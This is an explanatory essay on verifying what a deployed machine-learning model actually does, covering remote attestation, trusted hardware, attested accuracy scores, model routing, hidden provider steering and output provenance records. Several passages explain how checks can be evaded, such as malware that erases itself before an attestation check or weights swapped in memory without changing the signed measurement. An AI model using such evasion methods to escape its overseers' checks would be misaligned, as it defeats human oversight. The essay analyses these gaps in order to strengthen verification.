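# Attesting what a deployed machine-learning system did at run time and where its outputs came from

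## What does it mean to attest something about a machine-learning system?

In computer security, attestation is authenticated evidence about a system's state or actions that a remote party can check. Engineers developed it for ordinary computers. For example, a company might want to know which software a laptop runs before letting it onto the company network. In machine learning, the party asking is typically a customer or regulator who wants to know about a trained model on somebody else's servers. The party that makes a claim about its system is called the prover, and the party that checks the evidence is called the verifier.

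Some claims concern static properties, which belong to a fixed model, dataset or training run, such as accuracy on a named test set. A provider can gather evidence for such a claim once, before deployment. Other claims concern run-time properties, which describe what the deployed system does while it serves requests. Evidence for these claims has to come from the system as it runs. The most specific run-time claims are about output provenance, meaning which model, inputs, settings and code produced a given output.

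Suppose a clinic sends patient notes to a language model hosted by a provider and gets back a suggested diagnosis code for each note. The provider has published an attestation that a particular model scored 91 per cent accuracy on a named test set of clinical notes. The clinic accepts that figure but wants to know whether the code now on the doctor's screen came from that model.

The clinic can check little from its side of the connection. The server's web certificate shows that the server belongs to the provider. The reply may carry a model name, but the provider's software writes that name. The clinic could send notes whose correct codes it already knows and count the errors, which would soon expose a very bad substitute. To distinguish a model that is 91 per cent accurate from a cheaper one that is 89 per cent accurate, it would need about 1,300 such notes (for a one-sided test at the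 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power), and the result would cover only the days on which it ran the test. The clinic cannot see the model's weights, the hidden instructions that the provider puts in front of each note, or any software that edits the answer before it is sent.

Attestation tries to fill this gap with a few cryptographic tools. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same string. The hash of a model file therefore works as its fingerprint, and changing a single weight changes the hash. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a message, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. A nonce is an unpredictable number that the verifier uses only once, so any answer containing it must have been produced after the verifier sent it.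 A commitment is a short published value that fixes hidden data, so the owner cannot change the data later without being noticed. The simplest way to make a commitment is to hash the data together with a random string. The owner opens it by revealing the data and the string.

### Remote attestation, step by step

A measurement, in this field, is a cryptographic hash of code, data or configuration that a machine takes for comparison with an expected value. The expected value is the reference value, and the verifier either computes it or obtains it from a party it trusts. Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm (2020), in *Remote Attestation*, describe the usual procedure as a challenge and a response. With hardware that measures software as it loads, the exchange between clinic and provider would go like this:

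1. The clinic's software generates a nonce and sends it to the provider's server.
2. The server's hardware supplies its measurements of the software that the server loaded.
3. The hardware signs those measurements together with the nonce, using a key that no other software on the server can read.
4. The clinic checks the signature, confirms that the nonce is its own, and compares the measurements with the reference values.

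If any check fails, the clinic does not send the patient note. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's attestation architecture, gives almost the same example, in which a healthcare system refuses to transmit records to a machine not known to be in a good state. It also separates the verifier from the "relying party" that acts on the verdict. A small clinic would probably want this separation, because it could pay a specialist to appraise the evidence and would then need to read only the result.

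Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), a feature of its server processors, shows what the steps involve in practice. When the host creates a protected virtual machine, the hardware hashes the machine's firmware into a 48-byte register that stays fixed for as long as the machine exists, according to *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026). Four more registers record what the machine loads after that, such as boot parameters. Software cannot simply write to these four. It can only extend them, by a rule that *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) gives as

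new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ data),

where SHA-384 is a standard hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Each value depends on the one before it, so software can add an entry to the history but cannot take one out. To answer a challenge, the virtual machine requests a report and puts the nonce into a 64-byte field that the caller may fill. A small signing program, which the processor also protects, checks the report and signs it, and the signed version is a "quote". The signing key leads through a chain of certificates to an Intel certificate authority, as *SoK* (2025), a review of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, sets out.

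Attestation does not stop a machine from running bad software. *Property Attestation* (Poritz, Schunter and colleagues, 2004) makes this point about an earlier design, in which each program measures the next one before starting it. Malicious code can still run under that design, but its hash will be in the record, and the record will no longer match the reference value.

The nonce shows only that the hardware signed the report after the clinic asked for it. Birkholz and colleagues note that the values inside a report may be much older than the signature, for instance when they date from boot. Banks and colleagues describe a protocol, illustrated with small internet-connected devices, in which the device hashes its memory again for every challenge, so the nonce also shows that the measurement was taken after the request. A TDX quote, by contrast, carries a launch measurement that may be weeks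 old. If an attacker exploits a bug to take over the software after launch, and nothing extends the registers, the next quote will contain the same measurements as the last.

### What trusted hardware protects, and from whom

The signature would be worthless if the provider could read the key or alter the measurements. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. It is a hardware-isolated area that can sign reports about the software inside it, and other software on the host machine cannot read or alter its contents. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), an industry document, defines a TEE as an environment that provides some level of assurance that outsiders cannot view or change the data in use or change the running code.

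Some TEEs, such as Intel's older SGX, protect part of a single program. Others, called confidential virtual machines, protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Examples are TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Because they protect the whole machine, a provider can run its existing software without rewriting it (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026, *PAL\*M*). The protected area can also include recent Nvidia graphics processors, which matters because a language model needs a graphics processor to run at a reasonable speed.

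Without this protection, the clinic's notes, the model's replies and the weights all sit in the host's memory as readable text and numbers during processing, where an operator with enough privileges can inspect them. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that the protection reduces throughput by about 1 to 3 per cent on a well-configured system and 30 to 40 per cent with standard serving software in its default configuration. They work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, and they assumed that the security guarantee holds.

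How far that guarantee reaches depends on the attacker. In its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI distinguishes between another customer on the same machine, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access, and the manufacturer or its suppliers. ANSSI recommends confidential virtual machines as an extra layer of defence against other customers. It finds that they also make attacks by an administrator harder, but judges them not secure enough to withstand targeted, active ones. It notes that the hardware vendors' security targets exclude physical attackers and compromised manufacturers.

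The sources disagree about physical access. The Confidential Computing Consortium says a TEE should keep out people with physical access and resist simpler attacks, such as monitoring the memory bus. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude attacks on the memory bus from their threat model. The difference matters to the clinic because the party whose claim it wants to check may own the building that houses the server. TDX's security objectives exclude availability because the host can always decline to run the machine, according to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026).

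Better hardware would not change the fact that the clinic did not write the program. In the usual account of confidential computing, the customer writes the program and distrusts only the machine beneath it. But a TEE can work as designed while running code that copies every patient note to the provider's disk. ANSSI concludes that users can never meaningfully attest "confidential services", in which a cloud provider runs its own software inside a TEE for many users, and that they should treat these services with the same caution as the ordinary version. That "never" seems too strong if the provider publishes its code or lets an outsider examine it, because the clinic then has a reference value whose meaning it knows. If the provider does neither, the clinic receives a genuine signature over a string of bytes but has nothing to compare those bytes with.

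### From configurations to properties

Much the same difficulty came up in 2004 with personal computers. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, had specified a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, that could sign hashes of the software a computer had started. In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (2004), Sadeghi and Stüble objected that a verifier cares whether a computer meets its requirements, such as keeping processes strictly apart, and hardly ever cares about the computer's exact configuration. Poritz and colleagues at IBM's Zurich laboratory made the same case that year.

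Sadeghi and Stüble's complaints apply to the clinic with little change. A verifier that works from hashes must know every acceptable combination of components, and each patch alters the hash. The prover must disclose its full configuration, which helps attackers and which a model provider would probably consider a trade secret. Sadeghi and Stüble also worried that powerful companies would accept only mainstream configurations and shut out alternatives such as Linux.

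Their remedy, property attestation, relies on a trusted third party that examines a configuration S, decides that it has a property P, and signs the pair (S, P) as a "property certificate". The hardware separately signs a quote containing S and the verifier's nonce. Suppose the clinic wants P to be "keeps no copy of the notes". It learns from the quote that this server has configuration S and from the certificate that S keeps no copies, so it may conclude that this server keeps none. This conclusion is justified only if both signatures are valid, the nonce is the clinic's own, the certified property is the one the clinic asked about, and S is the same in both documents.

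The third party now has to do all the difficult work of judging the software. Sadeghi and Stüble conceded that determining a configuration's properties automatically was difficult, if not impossible, in practice, so they relied on a certificate instead. If someone later finds a bug in S that means P no longer holds, every signature will still verify, so the third party must revoke the certificate. Short expiry dates would limit the damage, but Sadeghi and Stüble thought this solution simple but unsatisfying.

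The provider may still want to hide S from the clinic. Poritz and colleagues proposed an intermediary that sees the configuration and passes on only its properties. The alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which proves cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the hidden data. In a typical construction, the prover must answer random challenges, and if the statement is false, it has a negligible chance of answering them all consistently. In one of Sadeghi and Stüble's schemes, the third party publishes a list of all configurations with property P, and the prover shows that a hidden configuration signed by the hardware is on the list. The clinic would learn that the server runs one of the listed configurations, but not which one.

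Accuracy is hard to attest with this scheme because it can't be read from a list of installed software; someone has to run the model and count its correct answers. In *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) therefore ran the evaluation inside a TEE, which signs a statement binding the score to the model and the test data. Chantasantitam and colleagues extended the approach to large language models. The clinic's 91 per cent is such a score. Duddu and colleagues explain that trusting it requires trusting the TEE's manufacturer, as well as outside certifiers for facts that no computation can establish, such as where the test data came from.

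### Where the confidence could come from

The clinic's confidence in a claim about a running system can come from hardware, repeated computation or mathematical proof. If it relies on hardware, the clinic must trust the chip's manufacturer, the physical security of the machine, and whoever says what the measured software does. The Swiss national cyber security centre (NCSC) says that the operator has no access to the data provided that the hardware works as intended, so trust shifts to the hardware's supplier.

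In repeated computation, another party runs the same model on the same note and compares the answers. The clinic must trust that this party is honest and has the right model, and that two honest runs would agree closely enough for a mismatch to count as evidence. With a mathematical proof, the provider commits to a model and proves that it yields this code when given this note. The clinic must then trust the proof system and the software that checks it, and needs some reason to believe that the committed model is the one that scored 91 per cent.

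## Why does a certificate about a model not settle what the running system does?

A provider's attested accuracy score proves something about one past computation. Duddu and colleagues show how much such a proof covers by stating exactly what a verifier may conclude from each signature in the Laminator system.

### How an attested score comes about

Laminator uses Intel's SGX, and the part of a program that SGX protects is called an enclave. The provider starts an enclave containing a short Python script, the "measurer", and the machine-learning library PyTorch. A tool called Gramine hashes the script and the library files and includes those hashes in the enclave's own measurement. An accuracy attestation then takes four steps:

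1. The enclave reads the model M and the test set D, and hashes both as it reads them.
2. The script runs M on all N records in D and computes accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[M(x) = y]. The bracket counts 1 when the model's answer M(x) matches the correct label y, and 0 otherwise.
3. The script outputs the hash of M, the hash of D and the accuracy. The hardware signs a quote containing a hash of this output and the enclave's measurement.
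4. The verifier checks the signature and looks up the enclave's measurement in a list of the claims that each enclave may make.

Without the last step, a provider could write a script that always outputs 99 per cent and get a genuine hardware signature for it. Duddu and colleagues hard-coded the list into their prototype's verifier. In practice, somebody would have to read and endorse each script.

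A fairness attestation works the same way with a different formula, such as demographic parity, |P(M(X) = 0 | S = 0) − P(M(X) = 0 | S = 1)|, where S is a sensitive attribute such as sex. This is the difference between the two groups in how often the model outputs 0. A robustness attestation takes two stages. The enclave first creates a test set of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered by a small amount ε to make the model err, and signs an attestation for that set. It then measures the model's accuracy on the altered inputs.

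Duddu and colleagues tested Laminator on six small models, using census records, photographs of faces and film reviews. Hashing and signing took little time, adding at most 0.35 per cent to an accuracy evaluation. For the larger film-review model, they added 0.14 seconds to a run of 109 minutes. The baseline evaluation also ran in an enclave, so these figures leave out any slowdown from the enclave itself. The researchers did not report separate times for fairness or robustness, and their largest model had 14.7 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model.

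The clinic learns from an accuracy attestation that a known program computed this score from these two files. That stays true whatever the provider does later, because the attestation contains no information about a server, a customer or a reply. It also doesn't guarantee that the computation was sensible. Duddu and colleagues give the example of differential privacy, a technique that limits what a model reveals about its training records. An attestation that the provider used the technique would still pass verification if the implementation had a bug.

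### Inference cards

Google, Hugging Face and other companies publish "model cards" and "datasheets", which describe a model and its training data before deployment. Duddu and colleagues added the "inference card", which describes a single prediction, because they thought each kind of evidence was of little use without the other. To judge a diagnosis code, the clinic needs to know both which model produced it and how accurate that model is.

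An inference card contains hashes of the model, the input and the output, and a signature attesting that the model returned that output for that input. The clinic would check that the model's hash matches the one in the accuracy attestation. The provider could not alter the code after the model produced it or later deny that the code came from that note.

Signing added much more noticeable overhead here. A hardware attestation took 23 to 32 milliseconds, while the smallest census model finished its whole task in 0.75 milliseconds. Total overhead ranged from about 40 per cent to 3,955 per cent. Duddu and colleagues then had the enclave create its own signing key at start-up, so that the hardware needed to attest only that key and the enclave could sign each prediction in software. This cut the overhead to between 17 and 117 per cent. (Their table lists these as 0.17 and 1.17 under a percentage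 heading, but they are ratios.) Signing several predictions together would also reduce the overhead per prediction.

A delay of 30 milliseconds would hardly matter for a language model that takes several seconds to answer. Hashing the weights for every answer would be a bigger problem, because the enclave hashed roughly 600 megabytes a second, so a 140-gigabyte model would take about four minutes. A provider would therefore have to hash the weights once, at start-up, and rely on them staying unchanged in memory.

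The clinic's provider has published only the accuracy score. Without inference cards or something similar, the service can perform worse than that score for any of five reasons, even if the score is correct.

### Another model answers

The provider may send a request to a different model to save money, cope with heavy demand or improve safety. Anthropic openly does so for safety. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has automated checks that can decline requests about topics such as cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the consumer apps automatically send a declined request to the most recent Opus model (Claude Opus 4.8 at the time) and notify the user. Developers using the API get a refusal unless they opt in to a retry.

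According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, a developer can name up to three permitted fallback models for the retry or let Anthropic choose one based on the category of the refusal. Anthropic does not publish the default routing for each model, but every reply names the model that produced it. After a fallback, later turns in the conversation can skip the requested model and go straight to the fallback model for about an hour.

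A certificate for Fable 5's weights would remain true throughout, but it would not cover the replies from Opus. This difference affects test results, and Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 in areas where the checks trigger. A clinic could plausibly trigger these checks, since beneficial life-sciences work can set off the biology check, according to the guide. Evaluators have the same difficulty, because a test run with fallback switched on may score a mixture of models. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records which model served each answer.

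To see how much a true certificate can leave out, suppose that the clinic's attested model had scored 94 per cent instead of 91. The provider sends 20 per cent of requests to a cheaper model that is 80 per cent accurate. If the requests are otherwise alike, the accuracy of the whole service is

0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 80% = 91.2%.

Many customers would tolerate an average loss of 2.8 percentage points, but the loss may fall on one group, because routers often choose requests by their content or source, as Anthropic's checks do. Suppose the 20 per cent of requests sent to the cheaper model are all the notes in one language. If each model is equally accurate in all languages, the codes for patients in that group are 80 per cent accurate, compared with 94 per cent for everyone else. The service average is still 91.2 per cent, but the group gets 45 per cent of the errors.

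The certificate stays true in both cases. An attested fairness score would not reveal the problem either, because the enclave would have computed it on the 94 per cent model alone. If the clinic tested the service with notes whose codes it already knew, it would need about 500 notes to detect the overall fall from 94 to 91.2 per cent (again at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power). About 33 notes in the affected language would be enough to detect the fall to 80 per cent there, but the clinic would first have to think of testing that language separately.

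### The same weights run with different settings

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampling rule picks one. The reply also depends on the instructions placed before the user's text, the numerical precision of the calculation, and any filter on the input or output. A provider can change all of these without changing the weights file or its hash. For example, Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to a small number of vetted partners with some safeguards lifted, so nobody could tell from a hash of the weights which of the two services had answered.

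Settings can also change by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its models' answers worse in August and September of that year.

The first was a routing error that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). It affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change to load balancing raised that to 16 per cent in the worst hour. As in the language example, the harm was uneven, because routing was "sticky" and a user whose request had reached a wrong server was likely to be sent back there. Anthropic attributes the fault to differently configured servers and does not mention a different model, so the case belongs here even though a router caused it.

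The second fault was a misconfiguration on servers that used Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, so some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.

The third involved both numerical precision and sampling. The model computed its probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits. Different parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and sometimes the program dropped the most probable token altogether. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results,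 but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A repeat of the clinic's accuracy test might well have missed it too. Hashing the serving software would have identified the new version, but Anthropic had approved that version, so its hash would presumably have been on the list of reference values. Anthropic also says in the postmortem that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. That may be true, but customers had no evidence to check it against.

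The software in front of the model can matter as much as the servers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers a later set of complaints, in March and April 2026, about its programming tool. The company had lowered the tool's default reasoning effort, and a bug was discarding the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. Anthropic had also added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, that asked for shorter answers. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from that line, but broader tests later found a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation. Anthropic says its API and the layer that runs the models were unaffected, so a customer who had checked only the hosted model would have found nothing wrong.

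In May 2025 an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the prompt of its chatbot Grok to make it give a specific response on a political topic, Newsday reported, citing the company. Grok then kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users on the social network X. xAI called the change unauthorised and said someone had circumvented its review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The change would not have affected a certificate for Grok's weights. Nor would it have affected a written promise that xAI reviews every prompt, since xAI had such a process and it failed. In response, xAI published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, IT-Online reported. Outsiders can now read a prompt and object to it, but they still have to trust xAI that the running chatbot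 uses it.

Anthropic also changed settings on purpose. Its original system card for Fable 5, which the software developer Willison (2026) quoted on his weblog, said the model would respond less effectively to requests for help in building frontier language models, and that users would not be told. Anthropic expected these safeguards to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. The methods included altering the prompt, applying "steering vectors", which shift a model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, and fine-tuning a small number of parameters. All three can leave the original weights file unchanged.

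In a statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguards because users can probe visible ones, which therefore take longer to make robust. Researchers objected, and within days the company switched to a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff." The public knew about the hidden version only because Anthropic had described it in the system card.

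### The system changes after the check

Security researchers call this problem "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. A verifier checks a system and relies on it later, but the system may change in between.

De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, studied the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem in small embedded devices, such as sensors that measure a city's energy use. Suppose a verifier checks each sensor once a day. An attacker can install software that reports false readings, let it run for most of the day, and restore the genuine program just before the check. A surprise check doesn't necessarily help, because the attacker may be watching the network for the request, and the malicious software can erase itself before the check runs. The sensor then passes with a fresh nonce, a valid signature and a correct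 measurement, even though it reported false readings for most of the day.

Checking more often gives an attacker less time between checks, but De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues argue that devices measuring themselves often enough to solve the problem would have little time left for their work. Their alternative, RATA, adds a small hardware component that records when the program memory last changed. The record sits in protected memory, and the attestation covers it. A verifier can then see how long the current program has been in place, and even malware that has since erased itself leaves a trace. One version needs a secure clock, while the other instead requires the device to authenticate the verifier's requests. RATA detects changes but does not prevent them, so legitimate updates remain possible.

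Intel's TDX keeps a similar history on a cloud server in extend-only registers, but these record only the changes that the server's software sends them. The provider's program could therefore replace the weights in memory without changing the next quote.

Two of the incidents above also show how briefly a change can last. The line in Claude Code's system prompt was in use from 16 to 20 April 2026, so checks on 15 and 21 April would both have missed it. xAI had reversed the change to Grok's prompt by the day after it was made. The clinic's accuracy score may be months old, and a provider could have made and undone many such changes since then.

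The same problem can arise within a single evaluation. If a program hashes a model file and then opens it again to load the weights, the host can swap the file between the two steps. Laminator avoids this by hashing the data as it reads them into memory, so it uses the same bytes it hashed.

### The clinic's notes differ from the test notes

Even if the provider changes nothing, the certified accuracy may not hold for the clinic's patients, because it is an average over a particular set of examples. Duddu and colleagues assume that the test set comes from the same distribution as the training data, but the clinic's patients may be quite different.

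Suppose 95 per cent of the test notes are in English and 5 per cent in Portuguese, and the attested model gets 95 per cent of the English notes right but only 75 per cent of the Portuguese ones. Its overall score is 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 75% = 94%. At a clinic where 40 per cent of the notes are in Portuguese, the same model would score 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 75% = 87%, even though every hash would match and the provider would have done nothing dishonest.

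These numbers are invented, but Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 system card that its model's output quality varies by language. An outside certifier could vouch for the source of the test notes and the reliability of their labels, but it has not seen the clinic's notes. A separate attested score for each language would be more useful, because the clinic could weight the scores by its own mix of patients. The result would still be inaccurate if the clinic's notes differed from the test notes in some other way, such as the illnesses they describe.

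### Someone corrupts the running program

An enclave's measurement, like the launch measurement in a TDX quote, stays the same however the program's memory changes afterwards.

If the provider's serving program mishandles very long notes, an attacker can submit one that overwrites neighbouring data in memory, perhaps including another patient's diagnosis code. In a more elaborate version, called a code-reuse attack, the attacker makes the program execute its own instructions in an order its programmers never intended. The trusted hardware prevents other software on the host from writing to the enclave's memory, but here the program inside the enclave does the writing, and the measurement taken at startup remains genuine.

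None of the company accounts above describes this kind of attack. RATA would not detect it, because the attacker never modifies the stored program. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues treat it as a separate problem that requires "runtime attestation" of what the program does while it executes. They note that most such techniques for small devices also rely on an ordinary check of the stored program, since a record of how a program ran is hard to interpret without knowing which program it was.

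## What would a claim about an output's origin have to cover?

Suppose the clinic sends a note about a patient with a cough and a fever, and the code for pneumonia appears on the doctor's screen. To say where that code came from, the provider would have to list everything that could have put a different code there. The easiest way to build the list is to start at the screen and work back towards the model.

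### From the screen back to the weights

Other programs often handle a reply after the model produces it. The provider's software may shorten the text, translate it, or turn a phrase such as "probable pneumonia" into a code by looking it up in a list. If the list is out of date, the screen can show the wrong code even though the model was right. A claim about origin therefore has to cover any later edits and who made them, since a reply may pass through several companies. *AEX* (2026) proposes adding signed records to existing language-model services. When a trusted intermediary rewrites a reply, a signed receipt links the old text to the new, so the clinic can trace the final version back to the original.

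The record also has to say when the output was generated. A provider can save money by storing replies and returning an old one when the same note arrives again, and the stored code might date from before the provider fixed a fault. The clinic's nonce would not reveal this, because it would date only the signature.

The claim would also have to cover the serving code, the program that loads the weights and runs them. Anthropic's sampling code had a bug that sometimes dropped the most probable token. A similar bug could replace "pneumonia" with the model's second choice even if the weights, the note and the settings were all as stated.

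Providers also deliberately influence the choice of tokens through steering and filters. A filter might restrict the reply to a list of approved codes. If the right code isn't on the list, the model will output the best of the listed codes.

The decoding rule turns the model's probabilities into text. Suppose the model gives the code for pneumonia a probability of 0.6 and the code for bronchitis 0.4, and each code is a single token. A rule that always picks the most probable token returns pneumonia every time, while a rule that draws at random according to the probabilities returns bronchitis in about four runs out of ten. With the random rule, the seed, or starting number for the random-number generator, determines which code a particular run returns.

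The context is everything the model receives before it answers, and the clinic wrote only part of it. The model could answer "bronchitis" because of a hidden instruction to choose the milder diagnosis in doubtful cases, an earlier patient's note left in the conversation, an outdated guideline that the system retrieved, or a laboratory tool that returned someone else's blood count. For retrieved documents, the record needs a hash of the contents, because the page at a web address can change.

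Finally, the claim would have to cover the weights, the tokenizer and the number format. A hash of the weights file can miss the last two. The tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each one a number, so with the wrong tokenizer, the model would receive different numbers for the same note. Providers also often round weights from 16 bits to 8 or 4 to save memory. Rounding changes each weight slightly, which can reverse the order of two codes with almost equal probabilities. A hash of the original 16-bit file would not identify the rounded weights that the machine used.

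### One equation and three strengths of claim

Most of these fields fit into one equation,

y = F(W, c, s, r),

where y is the model's reply before any later edits and F is the serving code. W stands for the weights with their tokenizer and number format, c for the whole context, s for the settings (the decoding rule, steering and filters), and r for the randomness. The time and the later edits are not in the equation, so the record has to list them separately.

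The record must include the seed, r, because both pneumonia and bronchitis are consistent with the rest of it. Recording the seed afterwards doesn't entirely solve the problem, because a provider that preferred bronchitis could try seeds until one produced it, then record that seed. This would take two or three attempts on average. The clinic could prevent this by requiring the provider to derive the seed from the clinic's nonce.

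A provider could make three claims about such a record, each stronger than the one before:

1. Somebody recorded these values together.
2. Running F on W, c, s and r gives y.
3. That run wrote y, and nothing else did.

If the provider signs the record with its own key, the clinic learns only that the provider recorded the values together. Suppose, as before, that the provider has a model that is 94 per cent accurate and a cheaper one that is 80 per cent accurate. Its software could send the note to the cheaper model and sign the answer together with a hash of the better model. The signature would verify, because it shows only who signed the values and that nobody has changed them since. The clinic has to trust the provider for everything else. *AEX* states that its signatures do not prove which weights the provider used or that there was no hidden prompt. The signature still has some value,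 because the provider can't deny having made the record if evidence later shows that it was false.

The record can contain hashes in place of the patient's note and the provider's prompt, so that neither becomes public. But a plain hash would not hide the diagnosis code, because anyone could hash every code in the official list and see which one matched. The record therefore needs a commitment, which mixes in a random string.

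To support a claim about an output's origin, the provider needs evidence that it could not have fabricated. *KNOX* (2026), a design for letting regulators supervise tests of generative models, runs the model on trusted hardware, across a protected virtual machine and a protected graphics processor. The system hashes the weights once per run, then hashes the input and output of every call. A verifier may then conclude that the model with those hashed weights produced a given output from a given input.

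*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) chains a signature for the model and one for each party's input into a final signature that also covers the system prompt and the output. Changing the model or any input invalidates the final signature. The system can also have a second model check whether the output leaks private data, and bind the result to the exact output it checked. The final signature has no separate entry for the decoding rule or the seed, so a verifier would have to establish those another way, such as by examining the serving code.

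Hardware evidence typically shows which program the machine loaded, and the verifier infers from the program that the equation holds. That inference fails if something else could have written y. If an overlong note corrupts memory after the model finishes but before the program hashes the reply, the signed record will contain the altered code. To rule this out, the verifier needs evidence about what happened in memory while the program ran.

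### Steering that users cannot see

Camargo (2026) argues in *The Invisible Editorial Layer* that replies alone generally cannot show which part of a service caused a change. The clinic may therefore be unable to fill in some of these fields just by studying the replies.

Before choosing a token, a model gives each candidate w a score z(w), called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. A provider can add a bonus to the score:

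z′(w) = z(w) + λ · b(w).

Here b(w) is larger for tokens the provider favours, and λ sets the strength of the steering. The bonus multiplies each token's probability by exp(λ · b(w)), and the program then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

Suppose an insurer pays the provider to favour bronchitis because it costs less to treat, and the provider adds 1 to the logit for bronchitis. Its probability rises from 0.4 to

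0.4e / (0.6 + 0.4e) ≈ 0.64.

Bronchitis is now the more likely code, although the provider has not changed the weights or the prompt. Camargo calls this kind of undisclosed commercial steering "Probability Placement". Unlike a hidden prompt, a change to the logits leaves no text in the context that a user might extract. It can also leave every answer possible, so users don't run into an obvious gap as they might with censorship.

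Now imagine a second provider whose weights give bronchitis a probability of 0.64 without any steering. The two services would return the two codes equally often. Camargo proves the general case in a few lines. Take a model with probabilities P(w) and any target probabilities Q(w) that use only tokens the model could produce. If the provider sets

b(w) = (1/λ) · log(Q(w) / P(w)),

the steering multiplies each P(w) by Q(w)/P(w), which leaves exactly Q(w). A different model could produce Q(w) with no steering at all. Somebody who sees only the outputs cannot tell these two systems apart, however many outputs they collect.

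The proof covers a single fixed context. A steering program that imitated another model on every possible note would need the right Q for each one, and finding it might require running the other model anyway. Real steering rules are probably simpler and may leave patterns an auditor could find. Camargo accepts that timing measurements, access to the model's probabilities, controlled comparisons or inside access could narrow down the cause.

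Finding a change is much easier than explaining it. If the clinic had a trusted copy of the attested model to compare with the service, it could detect a rise in bronchitis answers from 40 to 64 per cent by sending the service the same note about 30 times (at the 5 per cent significance level with 80 per cent power). The clinic still wouldn't know whether the provider had steered the model, rewritten the hidden prompt or swapped the weights.

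Camargo's paper is conceptual and does not claim that any major provider secretly steers its models for political or commercial ends. However, the hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5 show that a large provider has been willing to steer replies without telling the affected users.

Because outputs are not enough, Camargo proposes that the provider sign a record of its configuration:

R = Sign(H(θ), H(I), H(S), H(C), t).

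H is a hash function, θ the weights, I the steering and filtering policies, S the sampler settings, C the serving code and t the time. The formula covers W, s and F from the equation above, provided that the hash of the weights also covers the tokenizer and number format. It includes neither the prompt nor the reply, so the clinic could learn which configuration the provider was running at noon but couldn't connect that configuration to the code on the doctor's screen.

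Camargo also suggests a "deployment manifest", which adds hashes of the system prompt, the retrieved context and any changes to the model's internal activations. An auditor could use it to check whether a service had changed since its evaluation. The manifest has no hash of the reply either, so a provider would need to add one, along with the clinic's note and the seed, for the record to describe a particular answer.

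A hash cannot show whether a steering policy is fair, so Camargo wants independent auditors to compare the policies with what the provider has declared, and wants the provider to record every change in a log that it cannot secretly rewrite.

### Marks that travel with the text

A signed record can easily get separated from the reply it describes. If the doctor copies the model's explanation into the patient's file, the record probably won't be copied with it. C2PA manifests and statistical watermarks attach the evidence to the content itself.

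C2PA is an industry standard for signed metadata, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The tool that creates a piece of content writes a manifest containing a hash of the content and statements about it, for example that a generative model made it. The tool's operator signs the manifest with a key, and a certificate identifies the key's owner. If someone later edits the content, their software can add a new manifest that refers to the old one. A verifier recomputes the hash, which detects even a one-word change since the last signature.

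A manifest ties an output to a signer and can also name the tool and the time. An attacker can't forge another company's signature without its key, but any signer can sign a false statement about its own content. A provider could add hashes of the weights, context and settings, but the clinic would still have to take the provider's word that they were the right ones. Manifests are also easy to remove. With text, copying the words without the metadata is usually enough, and a missing manifest proves nothing because most text never had one.

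A statistical watermark lies in the choice of words, so it survives copying. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, the program uses a pseudorandom rule to mark part of the vocabulary as preferred at each step and makes those tokens more likely. Someone who knows the rule can count the preferred tokens in a text. If half the vocabulary is preferred at each step, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 preferred tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 130 would be more than four standard deviations above the average.

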